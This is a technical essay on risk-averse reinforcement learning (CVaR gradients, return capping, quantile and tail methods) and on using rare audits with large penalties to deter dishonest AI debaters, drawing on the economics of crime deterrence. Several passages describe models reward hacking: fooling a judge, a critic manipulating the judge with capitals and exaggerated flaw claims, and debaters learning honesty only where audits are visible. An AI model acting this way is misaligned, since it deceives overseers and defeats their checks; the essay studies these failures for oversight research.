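Static CVaR applies to the total reward of an episode, while dynamic CVaR applies the same rule at every step to the value of what follows. The two can differ greatly. In the chain of three mishaps, each with probability 1/10, static CVaR at α = 0.01 gives the risk of the penalty a value of −100. Dynamic CVaR gives it −1,000, because at each step the next mishap fills the entire worst 1% of outcomes. With six mishaps, the penalty has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and the static value is −0.1 while the dynamic value is still −1,000.

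Dynamic CVaR suits ordinary step-by-step training because the best action depends only on the current situation. But *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) notes that dynamic CVaR is difficult to interpret and can produce behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic. Like most of the work discussed below, that paper uses static CVaR.

Static CVaR can make a learner abandon its own plan. Suppose there is a 1/100 chance of two mishaps, after which the learner can abort and lose 200 or continue and face a 1/10 chance of losing 1,000. At the start, with α = 0.01, a plan to abort has a CVaR of −200 and a plan to continue has a CVaR of −100, so the learner plans to continue. If the mishaps happen and it applies α = 0.01 afresh to the remaining outcomes, continuing has a CVaR of −1,000 and aborting has a CVaR of −200, so it aborts.

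The entropic criterion avoids this reversal when rewards are undiscounted, because the exponential of a sum is a product that can be evaluated one step at a time. With φ = 0.01, aborting is better both at the start (−6 against −314) and after two mishaps (−200 against −770).

To follow a static CVaR plan consistently, a policy generally has to know what has happened so far in the episode. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe a standard way to do this, which adds the running total of rewards to the learner's observation. It relies on the identity

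CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − R, 0)] }.

For a fixed y, the trainer can maximise the expression inside the braces like an ordinary reward. But that reward arrives only at the end of the episode, so it is again hard to tell which step was responsible for it. Many practical methods use policies that ignore the running total, at some loss of performance.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar and colleagues derived a policy gradient for static CVaR. Let f be the probability density of R, and let ν be the value at risk (VaR), the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Then

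CVaR = (1/α) ∫ R f(R) dR over R ≤ ν, where ∫ f(R) dR over R ≤ ν equals α.

A change in the policy changes both f and ν. Because the second integral must stay equal to α, differentiating it gives

f(ν)∇ν = −∫ ∇f dR.

Differentiating the first integral gives (1/α)[∫ R∇f dR + νf(ν)∇ν]. Substituting for f(ν)∇ν and using ∇f = f∇log f gives

∇CVaR = E[ (R − ν) ∇log f(R) | R ≤ ν ].

In the version for sampled episodes, the score of the whole episode replaces ∇log f. With a batch of N episodes and an estimate ν̂ taken from their ranked returns, the gradient estimate is

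(1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − ν̂) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ ν̂.

In REINFORCE any constant can serve as the baseline, but here it has to be ν. In the one-choice example with v = 0.5, applying plain REINFORCE to the worst 1% of episodes would give an estimate that averages −25, which is correct. If every reward were 100 lower, the choice would be the same, but the estimate would average +20 and training would encourage violations.

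The estimator uses only about αN of the N episodes in a batch. At α = 0.01, that is about three episodes from a batch of 256, and the penalty's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by 1/α, or 100. A batch with one penalty gives a gradient of −195, compared with −1.9 in ordinary training, and gradient-norm clipping reduces both to −0.5.

The benefit comes from batches without a penalty. When v = 0.5, the worst 1% of episodes contains the penalised violations and some compliant episodes, so ν = 0. Compliant episodes contribute nothing because R − ν = 0, and unpenalised violations rank too high to be included. A batch without a penalty therefore has zero gradient instead of one that pushes towards violation. Neither norm clipping nor Adam can then reverse the average update, and even a penalty clipped to −10 would push the policy away from violation. Risk aversion removes the competing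 gain of 0.2 but leaves penalties as rare as before, so the relative variance falls from about 3,100 to about 2,000, the same floor of 1/(qv) that it would approach with a very large M.

These benefits depend on the example's simple rewards and on the learner's starting behaviour. If compliant episodes earned anything between −1 and 1, the worst 1% of an ordinary batch would be episodes that earned little by chance, and the extra 0.2 from a violation would help lift an episode out of that group. If the learner starts out violating in more than 99% of its episodes, ν is 0.2, the few compliant episodes count as bad outcomes, and batches without a penalty again push the learner towards violation.

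A smaller α can leave no gradient. With α = 0.001 and 256 episodes, ν̂ is the worst return in the batch, so R − ν̂ is zero for the only episode in the tail, even if it was penalised. The estimator needs more than 1,000 episodes before a single penalty can affect the gradient. Tamar and colleagues prove that the estimator's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but warn that its variance is high when α is near zero. They recommend importance sampling, which significantly improved results when they trained a Tetris controller.

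### Blindness to success

A learner trained only on its worst episodes learns nothing from its best ones. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. Their Guarded Maze gives 16 points for reaching a target and deducts one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and, when present, deducts a random number of points averaging 32. The average loss from crossing is therefore 6.4 points. The short path has the highest mean return, while a longer path around the zone has the highest CVaR.

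With α = 5%, the optimiser uses only the worst 5% of episodes in each batch, which are usually those that met the guard or never reached the target. Episodes that successfully took the long path are excluded, so the optimiser is never trained on examples of the strategy it is supposed to find.

A flat tail can stop learning completely. Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. If β exceeds α, every episode in the CVaR tail has R = ν and the gradient vanishes. During standard CVaR training in the maze, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and had identical low returns. The probability of escaping such a barrier within n updates is at most

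n exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For a million updates with batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this is below one in ten million.

The one-choice learner can face a barrier when penalised episodes fill the whole tail. At α = 0.0001, this happens for every v above 0.1, and CVaR stays at −999.8. A learner at v = 0.5 would have to reduce its violations by four fifths before the objective improved.

Greenberg and colleagues attribute blindness to success to a confusion between bad luck and bad choices. Their algorithm, CeSoR, samples episodes with unfavourable conditions but lets the optimiser see good strategies within them. It has two parts:

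- Soft risk starts training at α = 1, which is ordinary average-reward training, and gradually lowers α to its target.
- A sampler learns which conditions produce the worst returns and makes them more frequent, with importance weights to correct for this. In the maze, it can change how often the guard appears and how much he charges.

Standard policy gradient methods for conditional value at risk (CVaR) learn only from the worst fraction α of episodes and discard the rest. "Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" proves that sampling directly from this tail would reduce the gradient's variance by a factor of at least 1/α, which makes up for the discarded episodes. Its method, CeSoR, approximates this by sampling high-risk conditions more often. In a maze, CeSoR learned to take the longer, safer path. In a driving task, its car kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, while a risk-neutral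 learner had an accident and a standard CVaR learner stayed too far back. The method requires control over at least some of the environment's randomness, as in a simulator.

Soft risk probably does not help much when audits are rare. Its initial risk-neutral stage again produces batches without penalties, which push the learner towards violation, and the learner could be violating in nearly every episode by the time α becomes small. Mead and colleagues similarly object that a policy can get stuck at the risk-neutral optimum when that optimum differs greatly from the risk-averse one.

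### Return capping

Return capping keeps every episode but replaces its return R with min(R, C), so any return above the cap C counts only as C. Mead and colleagues prove that maximising the average capped return gives the same best policy as maximising CVaR when C is the VaR of the best CVaR policy. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to the capped average, and the remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α)C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy that maximises the capped average must also have the best CVaR.

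Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training:

1. Collect a batch with the current policy.
2. Cap the returns at C and update the policy and critic with PPO.
3. Move C part of the way towards the VaR of the uncapped returns.
4. If C has fallen below a preset minimum, raise it to that minimum.

The trainer gives credit at each step by using the change in the capped running total as the reward. Setting a minimum value for the cap prevents the flat-tail problem. A natural choice for this minimum is slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

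In the one-choice example, the correct cap is 0, which removes the gain of 0.2 but keeps the penalty. The reward clipping in standard PPO code does the opposite. Capping also corrects the sign of GRPO's average update. A group without a penalty now has eight rewards of 0 and produces no update, so the only updates come from penalised groups, and these push slightly away from violation. As with the CVaR gradient, capping works here because all compliant episodes earn the same amount.

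Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the original CVaR gradient and with CVaR-PPO, a version of PPO trained only on the worst episodes. In a betting game, the learner starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average return but loses all the tokens in 74% of games. At α = 0.2, the learner trained with the original CVaR gradient bet nothing, and return capping achieved a better CVaR than either of the other methods.

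In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, with α = 0.05 and six training runs per method, the original gradient never learned to reach the target. CVaR-PPO found the path with the best CVaR in two runs, took the risky short path in one, and failed to reach the target in three. Return capping found the path with the best CVaR in all six. In a road-navigation task, CVaR-PPO performed about as well as return capping in six of its eight runs but did not learn to reach the goal in the other two.

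Whether the method works can depend on the minimum cap. In both maze environments, the theoretically correct cap gave poor results because the learner settled on the short path before discovering the long one. A lower cap made it indifferent to path length at first, so it explored more. In a simulated lunar landing, the do-nothing minimum was also unreliable. Using the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy instead required another 400,000 steps. These tests involved frequent risks, such as a guard in one episode out of five, and did not include a one-in-1,000 penalty.

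### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage add a second estimate of the same objective. CVaR at level α is the average of the VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so they maximise

(1 − ω) CVaR + ω × average VaR over levels from 0 to α.

The two terms are equal in value, but the gradient estimate for the CVaR term uses only the worst episodes, while the estimate for the VaR term can use every step of every episode with the help of a critic.

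For each state, the critic predicts many quantiles of total future reward. Each episode starts with a random quantile level between 0 and α, and the trainer updates the level after every step. Suppose the critic predicts −10 at the current level and the next reward is −4. Without discounting, the remaining target is −6, so the new level is the lowest one at which the critic predicts at least −6 from the new state. Actions receive a positive advantage if they make the result more likely to exceed its predicted quantile.

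In the simplest version, this advantage depends only on whether the result falls short, not on how far. That protects training from huge penalties, but M then has no direct effect on the size of the VaR term. The critic can also miss rare penalties because it predicts quantiles at evenly spaced levels, the lowest of which is 1/(2I) for I quantiles. It needs more than 500 quantiles to represent a one-in-1,000 penalty after a violation. With fewer, it can predict every quantile correctly and still miss the penalty.

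The experiments used ten training runs per method and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze with one hazardous square and α = 0.1, the CVaR gradient alone failed. Return capping learned to reach the goal but did not always choose the safe path, while the combined method learned to take the safe path quickly and consistently. In the lunar-landing task, where one half of the ground gave an extra noisy reward, only the combined method learned to land almost always on the other half. In a pole-balancing task, the combined method earned high reward while avoiding a noisy region, whereas the CVaR gradient was cautious but slow.

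The comparison may understate how well return capping performs. In the maze, Luo and Delage set the cap to the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes. Luo and Delage also removed PPO's clipping from all the methods to make the comparison more even. Whether their VaR update converges from an arbitrary start remains an open question, though reducing ω to zero during training would leave the ordinary CVaR gradient at the end.

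### Extrapolating the tail

When even the worst episodes are too few, a trainer can estimate the extreme tail from losses that are merely large. Davar and colleagues use the peaks-over-threshold method from extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale σ and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If s is the share of losses above u divided by α, the estimate for ξ between 0 and 1 is

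CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

The trainer chooses u automatically with goodness-of-fit tests, starting from 20 candidates between the 79th and 98th percentiles. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, simulates new episodes with the same random seed, and estimates the gradient from the change in CVaR.

In the first test, a policy with one parameter controlled the scale of losses that followed a generalised Pareto distribution. Each update used 2,000 episodes and aimed to reduce the worst 0.2% of losses, so plain averaging had only four tail observations to use. Extrapolation found the best parameter faster than plain averaging for all three tail shapes tested, and its advantage was largest for the heaviest tail. The test was easy for extrapolation because the losses followed exactly the tail distribution it assumed.

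The second test was hedging a financial option when the options needed for protection are expensive. The policy chose what fraction of one kind of risk to hedge, to minimise the worst 0.1% of losses. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths per setting found that the best fraction was about 0.60. Over 100 training runs, extrapolation came closer to this than plain averaging, especially with 1,000 paths per update instead of 10,000. Neither method converged exactly, because both are biased in finite samples.

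A modest error in ξ, the shape parameter of the fitted tail, can change the estimated risk severalfold. Suppose that 10% of losses exceed the threshold, the scale is 1 and the trainer is estimating CVaR for the worst 0.1% of losses. The estimate exceeds the threshold by 11 if ξ is 0.2, 24 if it is 0.4, 64 if it is 0.6 and 248 if it is 0.8. Davar and colleagues cap ξ at 0.9 to stop estimates from exploding, and use plain averaging when no threshold fits.

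This approach suits market losses, where extreme moves are larger versions of ordinary bad ones, but not a penalty after a random audit. The one-choice learner's rewards are 0, 0.2 and −999.8, and the third cannot be estimated from any amount of data about the first two. The method also needs a separate batch of simulated episodes for every policy parameter, so in its present form it cannot train a large neural network.

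### Measuring the tail of a finished policy

An evaluator may only want to know the CVaR of a policy that has finished training. Bourigault and colleagues show how to estimate it with fewer samples when the evaluator can start from any chosen situation and sample what happens next. Their method, tail-influence sampling, first draws a small pilot sample for every pair of situation and action. It uses the pilot to estimate how much the uncertainty about each pair contributes to uncertainty about the CVaR, then draws most of the remaining samples from the pairs that contribute most.

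On a grid task with a cliff and slippery ground, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete episodes for the same amount of sampling, and 41% lower than when samples were allocated by how often the policy visited each situation. But a pilot run of 100 draws misses a one-in-1,000 penalty about 90% of the time, and the method then treats the source of that penalty as harmless.

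This failure occurred in tests on language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers to multiple-choice questions. With six review calls and the largest budget, the basic method did worse than uniform sampling for two of the six models. An "anchored" version, which averages the allocation with one based on visits, reduced the error to 6% to 9% of the error under uniform sampling.

When failures are rarer than α, CVaR is just a rescaled mean, so a tail-specific allocation has no advantage. In reviews of numerical answers about financial reports, an allocation designed partly to estimate the mean beat the anchored tail-specific allocation in 15 of 16 comparisons.

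### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Researchers have applied CVaR to the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training, in which a reward model scores the language model's responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps an existing reward model and changes only this stage. It maximises the average reward, after subtracting a KL penalty, over the worst fraction α of responses instead of all of them. The KL coefficient is generally 0.1.

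This focuses training on the answers most likely to cause trouble, but it leaves most of the data unused. If a batch has 512 responses and α is 0.05, only about 26 affect a plain CVaR gradient. Responses can also rank among the worst for reasons other than harm. Answers to very difficult prompts may all score badly and fill the tail, while a rare harmful answer to an easy prompt stays outside it. An unusual but good answer may also rank lower because of its KL penalty. Comparing each response with others to the same prompt would reduce the first problem, but a small α would then require many responses per prompt.

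*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) optimises CVaR through its variational form, in which the trainer also chooses a reference value y. For a fixed y, this is equivalent to return capping with y as the cap, so only shortfalls below y affect the objective. The method avoids a hard selection of the worst responses, but because it gives no extra credit for scoring above y, the model may lose quality that average-reward training would have preserved.

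Neither form produces more examples of a rare failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) criticizes CVaR methods for this and proposes RePULSe, which learns to sample low-reward outputs more often and trains the model to make them less likely. The sampler searches for bad answers to a given prompt, whereas red-teaming searches for prompts that cause failures.

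Both the sampler and CVaR training still rely on the reward model to give bad answers low scores. If the reward model gives good scores to 999 out of 1,000 dishonest arguments, those 999 stay out of the worst-scoring fraction. The sampler would learn to produce answers that the reward model already scores poorly.

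## Deterring AI debaters with rare audits

An overseer who doesn't trust the reward model can have people check debates closely, but only a few of them. One plan is to audit one debate in 1,000 and set the penalty for dishonesty high enough to make up for how rare audits are. Economists have studied the same plan for deterring crime since the 1960s. It works under certain assumptions, several of which don't hold for a learner trained with gradients.

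### Becker's argument

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. If p is the probability of conviction and f is the fine, a risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected fine, pf. The state can therefore halve p and double f without changing the number of offences, and it spends less on police and courts. The larger fine costs society almost nothing, because other people receive what the offender pays. The state should therefore push p close to zero and raise f to match. In debate, p corresponds to the audit probability q, and f to the penalty M. Auditing one argument in 1,000 with a penalty of 1,000 should deter as well as auditing one in ten with a penalty of 10, with a hundredth as many audits.

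Becker did not claim that real offenders fit this case. He noted that judges tend to think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and that early estimates for seven serious crimes supported this view. In his model, this pattern means that offenders like risk, so the best p is well above zero. He also allowed that juries might refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe.

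Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, note that the offender's wealth limits this argument. For risk-neutral offenders, the best fine is everything the offender owns, since the state could raise any smaller fine and spend less on enforcement without weakening deterrence. A fine above that amount has no further effect. In training, the reward clipping limit caps penalties in the same way.

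### When offenders dislike risk

Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, proved that the best fine can be below the maximum if people are risk-averse. This is because a very high fine burdens those who still offend by more than the money they pay.

We can calculate the size of this burden using the entropic criterion with risk parameter φ = 1. To deter a violation worth 0.2, a fine that is certain to be imposed must exceed 0.2. A fine imposed on one violation in 1,000 must exceed 5.4, which averages only 0.0054 per violation. The two fines leave the offender equally badly off, but the state collects 37 times less from the second. The difference is a pure loss, and it can outweigh the saving on enforcement.

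A trainer collects no revenue from penalties, so this loss doesn't matter in training. Risk aversion also means that a smaller penalty is enough to deter, which looks very useful.

### The smallest penalty that deters

To find the smallest deterring penalty for the learner with one choice, compare violating every time with complying every time. For a learner that maximises average reward, the threshold is g/q, or 200, as before. Under the entropic criterion with φ = 1, the learner complies if

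E[exp(−R)] = e^(−0.2) (0.999 + 0.001 e^M) > 1.

This requires e^M > 222.4, or M > 5.4. Under CVaR at α = 0.01, the worst 1% of episodes for a learner that always violates are the 0.1% that incur the penalty and another 0.9% that don't. Their average is 0.2 − 0.1M, so M must exceed 2.

| Chance that a violation is penalised | Average reward | Entropic, φ = 1 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
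| 1 in 100 | 20 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 5.4 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 7.7 | 20 |

Much smaller penalties can therefore deter a risk-averse debater. At an audit rate of one in 1,000, both risk-averse thresholds are below a reward limit of 10, though the entropic one is slightly above a limit of 5. Standard PPO code would still clip these penalties, because it divides rewards by their running standard deviation before clipping them. With a penalty of 5.4 and v = 0.5, that standard deviation is about 0.16, so the penalised reward of −5.2 becomes about −34, beyond both limits. To benefit from the smaller penalty, the trainer has to turn off the division or hold the divisor constant.

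The entropic criterion also makes the penalty large again later in the pipeline. Maximising it with φ = 1 is equivalent to maximising the average of 1 − e^(−R). With M = 7, an unpenalised violation is then worth 0.18 and a penalised one about −897. These values are nearly a scaled copy of the original example's 0.2 and −999.8, and the relative variance is again about 3,100. A penalty of 7 can fit within the reward limit, but gradient clipping and Adam still operate on something close to a penalty of 1,000. CVaR has a similar effect, since its gradient multiplies the penalty by 1/α.

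The CVaR threshold of 2 also depends on where training starts. With M = 5, always violating has a CVaR of −0.30 and never violating has a CVaR of 0, so compliance is better. But reducing violations from 100% to 99.1% lowers CVaR to −0.48, because compliant episodes, which earn 0, replace violating episodes that gained 0.2 in the worst 1%. A gradient learner that violates almost every time is therefore stuck unless M exceeds 200, the same threshold as for average reward, whereas under the entropic criterion it doesn't get stuck this way.

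Neither criterion makes penalties more frequent, so 77% of batches of 256 flawed arguments still contain none.

Pure CVaR also leaves out successes, so it stops rewarding a debater for better ordinary arguments. Giving equal weight to average reward and CVaR restores half of that incentive and raises the threshold only to about 4. However, the gain of 0.2 then counts again, so batches without a penalty push the debater towards violation at half the usual strength.

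### What the learner knows about the odds

Trading frequency for severity requires offenders to have a fair idea of both, though Becker wrote that his approach doesn't require perfect knowledge. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that people know the probability and size of the fine, then relax this so that behaviour depends on what people believe them to be. These beliefs can be wrong because, for instance, tax authorities keep some of their reasons for an audit secret, and small probabilities are hard to judge. If people treat every probability below 1% as 1%, raising the true probability from 0.5% to 1% deters nobody further. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach point out that governments usually announce fines, but the intensity of monitoring is much harder to observe.

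If a gradient learner isn't given information about the audits, its only evidence of the detection rate comes from its training batches, and each batch gives a poor estimate. With plain REINFORCE and small steps, the errors average out over time, so the learner eventually behaves as if it had been given the true rate. With GRPO's normalisation, gradient clipping or Adam, the errors no longer cancel.

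Polinsky and Shavell find that the largest possible fine remains best when people misjudge it, provided the perceived fine rises with the real one. Reward clipping violates this condition. Suppose an overseer saves money by cutting the audit probability from q = 1/10 to q = 1/10,000 and raising the penalty from M = 20 to M = 20,000. The expected penalty is still 2. But if rewards are clipped at −10, the learner's expected loss falls from about 1 to about 0.001, far less than the gain of 0.2.

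They also mention a proposal to concentrate enforcement on part of the population, such as taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. An overseer could likewise audit every argument on one topic in 1,000. On that topic, a penalty just above 0.2 would deter dishonesty, and there would be almost no noise. But the debater can see the topic, so it could learn to be honest only on that one.

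### What a severe penalty costs to impose

A fine costs society little because the money passes from one party to another. A training penalty has no recipient, and its side effects grow with its size. A large penalty can disrupt the critic, suppress harmless habits that appeared in the same transcript, and slow other learning when the optimizer is Adam.

Mistaken penalties add to these drawbacks. Polinsky and Shavell explain that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, because deterrence depends only on the difference between what violators and innocent people expect to pay in fines. If violators expect to pay $1,000 and innocent people $200, the deterrent is $800. For rare audits, this loss is small. If auditors wrongly condemn 2% of the honest arguments they check, the difference in expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.98.

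Most of the penalties can fall on honest arguments. Suppose the debater is dishonest in one argument in 200. In a million arguments, audits catch five of the 5,000 dishonest ones and wrongly condemn about 20 honest ones, so four out of five penalties, each of 1,000, are mistaken. The average gradient still has the right sign, but a trainer would see this only after many penalties. An auditor who knew that most penalties were mistaken might hesitate to impose one in a doubtful case, much like Becker's juries, and q would fall further.

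### Frequent mild penalties against rare severe ones

Psychologists have tested Becker's trade. In four experiments, 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced temptations to break a rule under two enforcement policies with equal expected values. One used frequent inspections and small fines, and the other used rare inspections and large fines. Frequent inspections with small fines were more effective, especially among people who broke the rule more often when there was no enforcement.

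The severe policy still did worse when participants were told the size of the fine in advance. The advantage of frequent inspection grew as inspections became rarer and disappeared when they were moderately common. The researchers linked this to people's known tendency to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, a paper about behaviour in pandemics, attributes a similar success of gentle enforcement to people's reliance on small samples. Suppose someone judges a violation by the last ten times they committed it. If the chance of a fine is one in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none of those ten led to a fine. That falls to 35% if the chance of a fine is one in ten, and to 0.1% if it is one in two. This would explain why the effect fades at moderate odds. But the paper's first study can't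 isolate that explanation, because its enforcement also lowered the average return from reckless behaviour by 1.2 points and made responsible behaviour better every time.

The parallel with a gradient learner is close in some respects, since a GRPO group of eight answers is also a small sample. But the cause is different, because people themselves seem to underweight rare events, while plain REINFORCE gives them the correct weight on average.

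People also learn far more from one penalty than a policy-gradient learner does. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) used speed-camera records to follow more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their speeding rate fell by a third and their reoffending rate by 70%. Higher fines had little additional effect. For the one-choice learner under Adam, a single penalty of any size lowered the violation rate only from 50% to 49.8%. A driver can infer from one ticket that there is a camera on the road, but a policy-gradient update involves no such inference.

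The human evidence is mixed. In a student thesis, Wieclawski (2025) reports that most studies of crime data find that the probability of punishment matters more than its size, while the few laboratory experiments generally find that the size of the fine matters more. One possible reason is that participants who read the exact odds before deciding can work out an expected cost, whereas people who learn the odds by trial rely on what has happened to them. This can't fully explain the difference, because the announced fines in the four experiments didn't help.

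### Penalties the learner has only been told about

Unlike the learner with one choice, a language model can be warned in its prompt, for example that an auditor will check one argument in 1,000 and subtract 1,000 if it is dishonest. The model's training data presumably includes a lot about audits, fines and cheating, so it might behave honestly without ever receiving a penalty. In that case the full size of M could affect its behavior, because the trainer doesn't clip numbers in the prompt.

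This is the best argument for rare audits, but training continues after the warning and can undo its effect. Suppose the warning alone reduces the initial violation rate from 50% to 1%. If the trainer clips rewards at −10, a violation still earns 0.19 on average, and REINFORCE with η = 0.01 brings the rate back to 50% after about 57,000 episodes. The warning delays this return because the debater rarely violates at first and so has few rewards from violations to learn from. With the full penalty and no clipping, the average update makes violations less likely, which reinforces the warning.

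To test whether a model responds to the warning, a researcher could vary only the stated odds of an audit. Half of the prompts would give a rate of one in ten and half a rate of one in 10,000, while the real rate and the rewards stayed the same. A difference in honesty at the start of training would show that the model anticipates penalties. If the difference shrank later, the model would be relying more on experience than on the stated odds. The human experiments can't answer this for a language model, which may treat a stated probability quite differently from the way a person does.

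An overseer could also give the debater reason to believe its warnings by announcing a different audit rate in each prompt and auditing at that rate. A debater that had been penalized at announced rates of one in two and one in ten might then believe an announced rate of one in 1,000. But it might just as easily learn that low announced rates are safe, because it is almost never penalized at them.

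A warning that appears only in training prompts may also have no effect after deployment, because the model may have learned to be honest only when told of audits.

### How developers train debaters

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training language models on competition mathematics, with another language model judging every debate instead of auditing a rare few. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task properly. One debater, Alice, proposes a solution, and a second, Bob, criticises it. The judge reads the debate and decides whether Alice is correct, and that decision is the reward. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer.

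For comparison, they trained a single model whose solutions went straight to the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but true accuracy soon peaked and fell because the model had learned to fool the judge. With debate, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single model's best accuracy and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

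Bob also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capitals and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs, so the team limited the length of Bob's visible criticism, but not of his hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also prevent Bob from explaining some real flaws.

In this design, the penalty for a flawed solution is a lost debate, so deterrence depends on how often the judge catches flaws. Suppose that flawed solutions win 90% of debates and sound ones win 80%, because Bob sometimes talks the judge out of a correct answer. A flawed solution then earns 0.1 more on average than a sound one. Even if auditors caught every flaw, auditing one debate in 1,000 would cancel this gain only if the penalty exceeded 100. A better critic that caught 20% of flawed solutions instead of 10% would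 also remove the gain, with no rare penalty to clip and little extra noise. This comparison assumes that somebody can find the flaw. That assumption fails for an obfuscated argument, but an auditor would have the same difficulty with one.

The detection rate may also change during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its weaknesses. An auditor who always applies the same checks is one such source, although a debater penalised for only one in 1,000 violations would learn the weaknesses in those checks slowly.

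In a separate debate-style experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues varied the chance that a fault was penalised from 10% to 100%. Training corrected the fault more slowly as the chance fell, but they did not raise the penalty to compensate. Neither experiment combined rare audits with large penalties, so neither tests whether larger penalties can make up for less frequent audits.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton would have people audit the results of training and revise the rules of the debate, rather than penalize single arguments. They also suggest that developers worried about a deployed model could first train it for debate, then sometimes run the full debate on its answers. Such a check would probably cost much less than a human audit, so the overseer could run many more. Becker's model supports this approach, since cheaper and better detection lowers the optimal fine.
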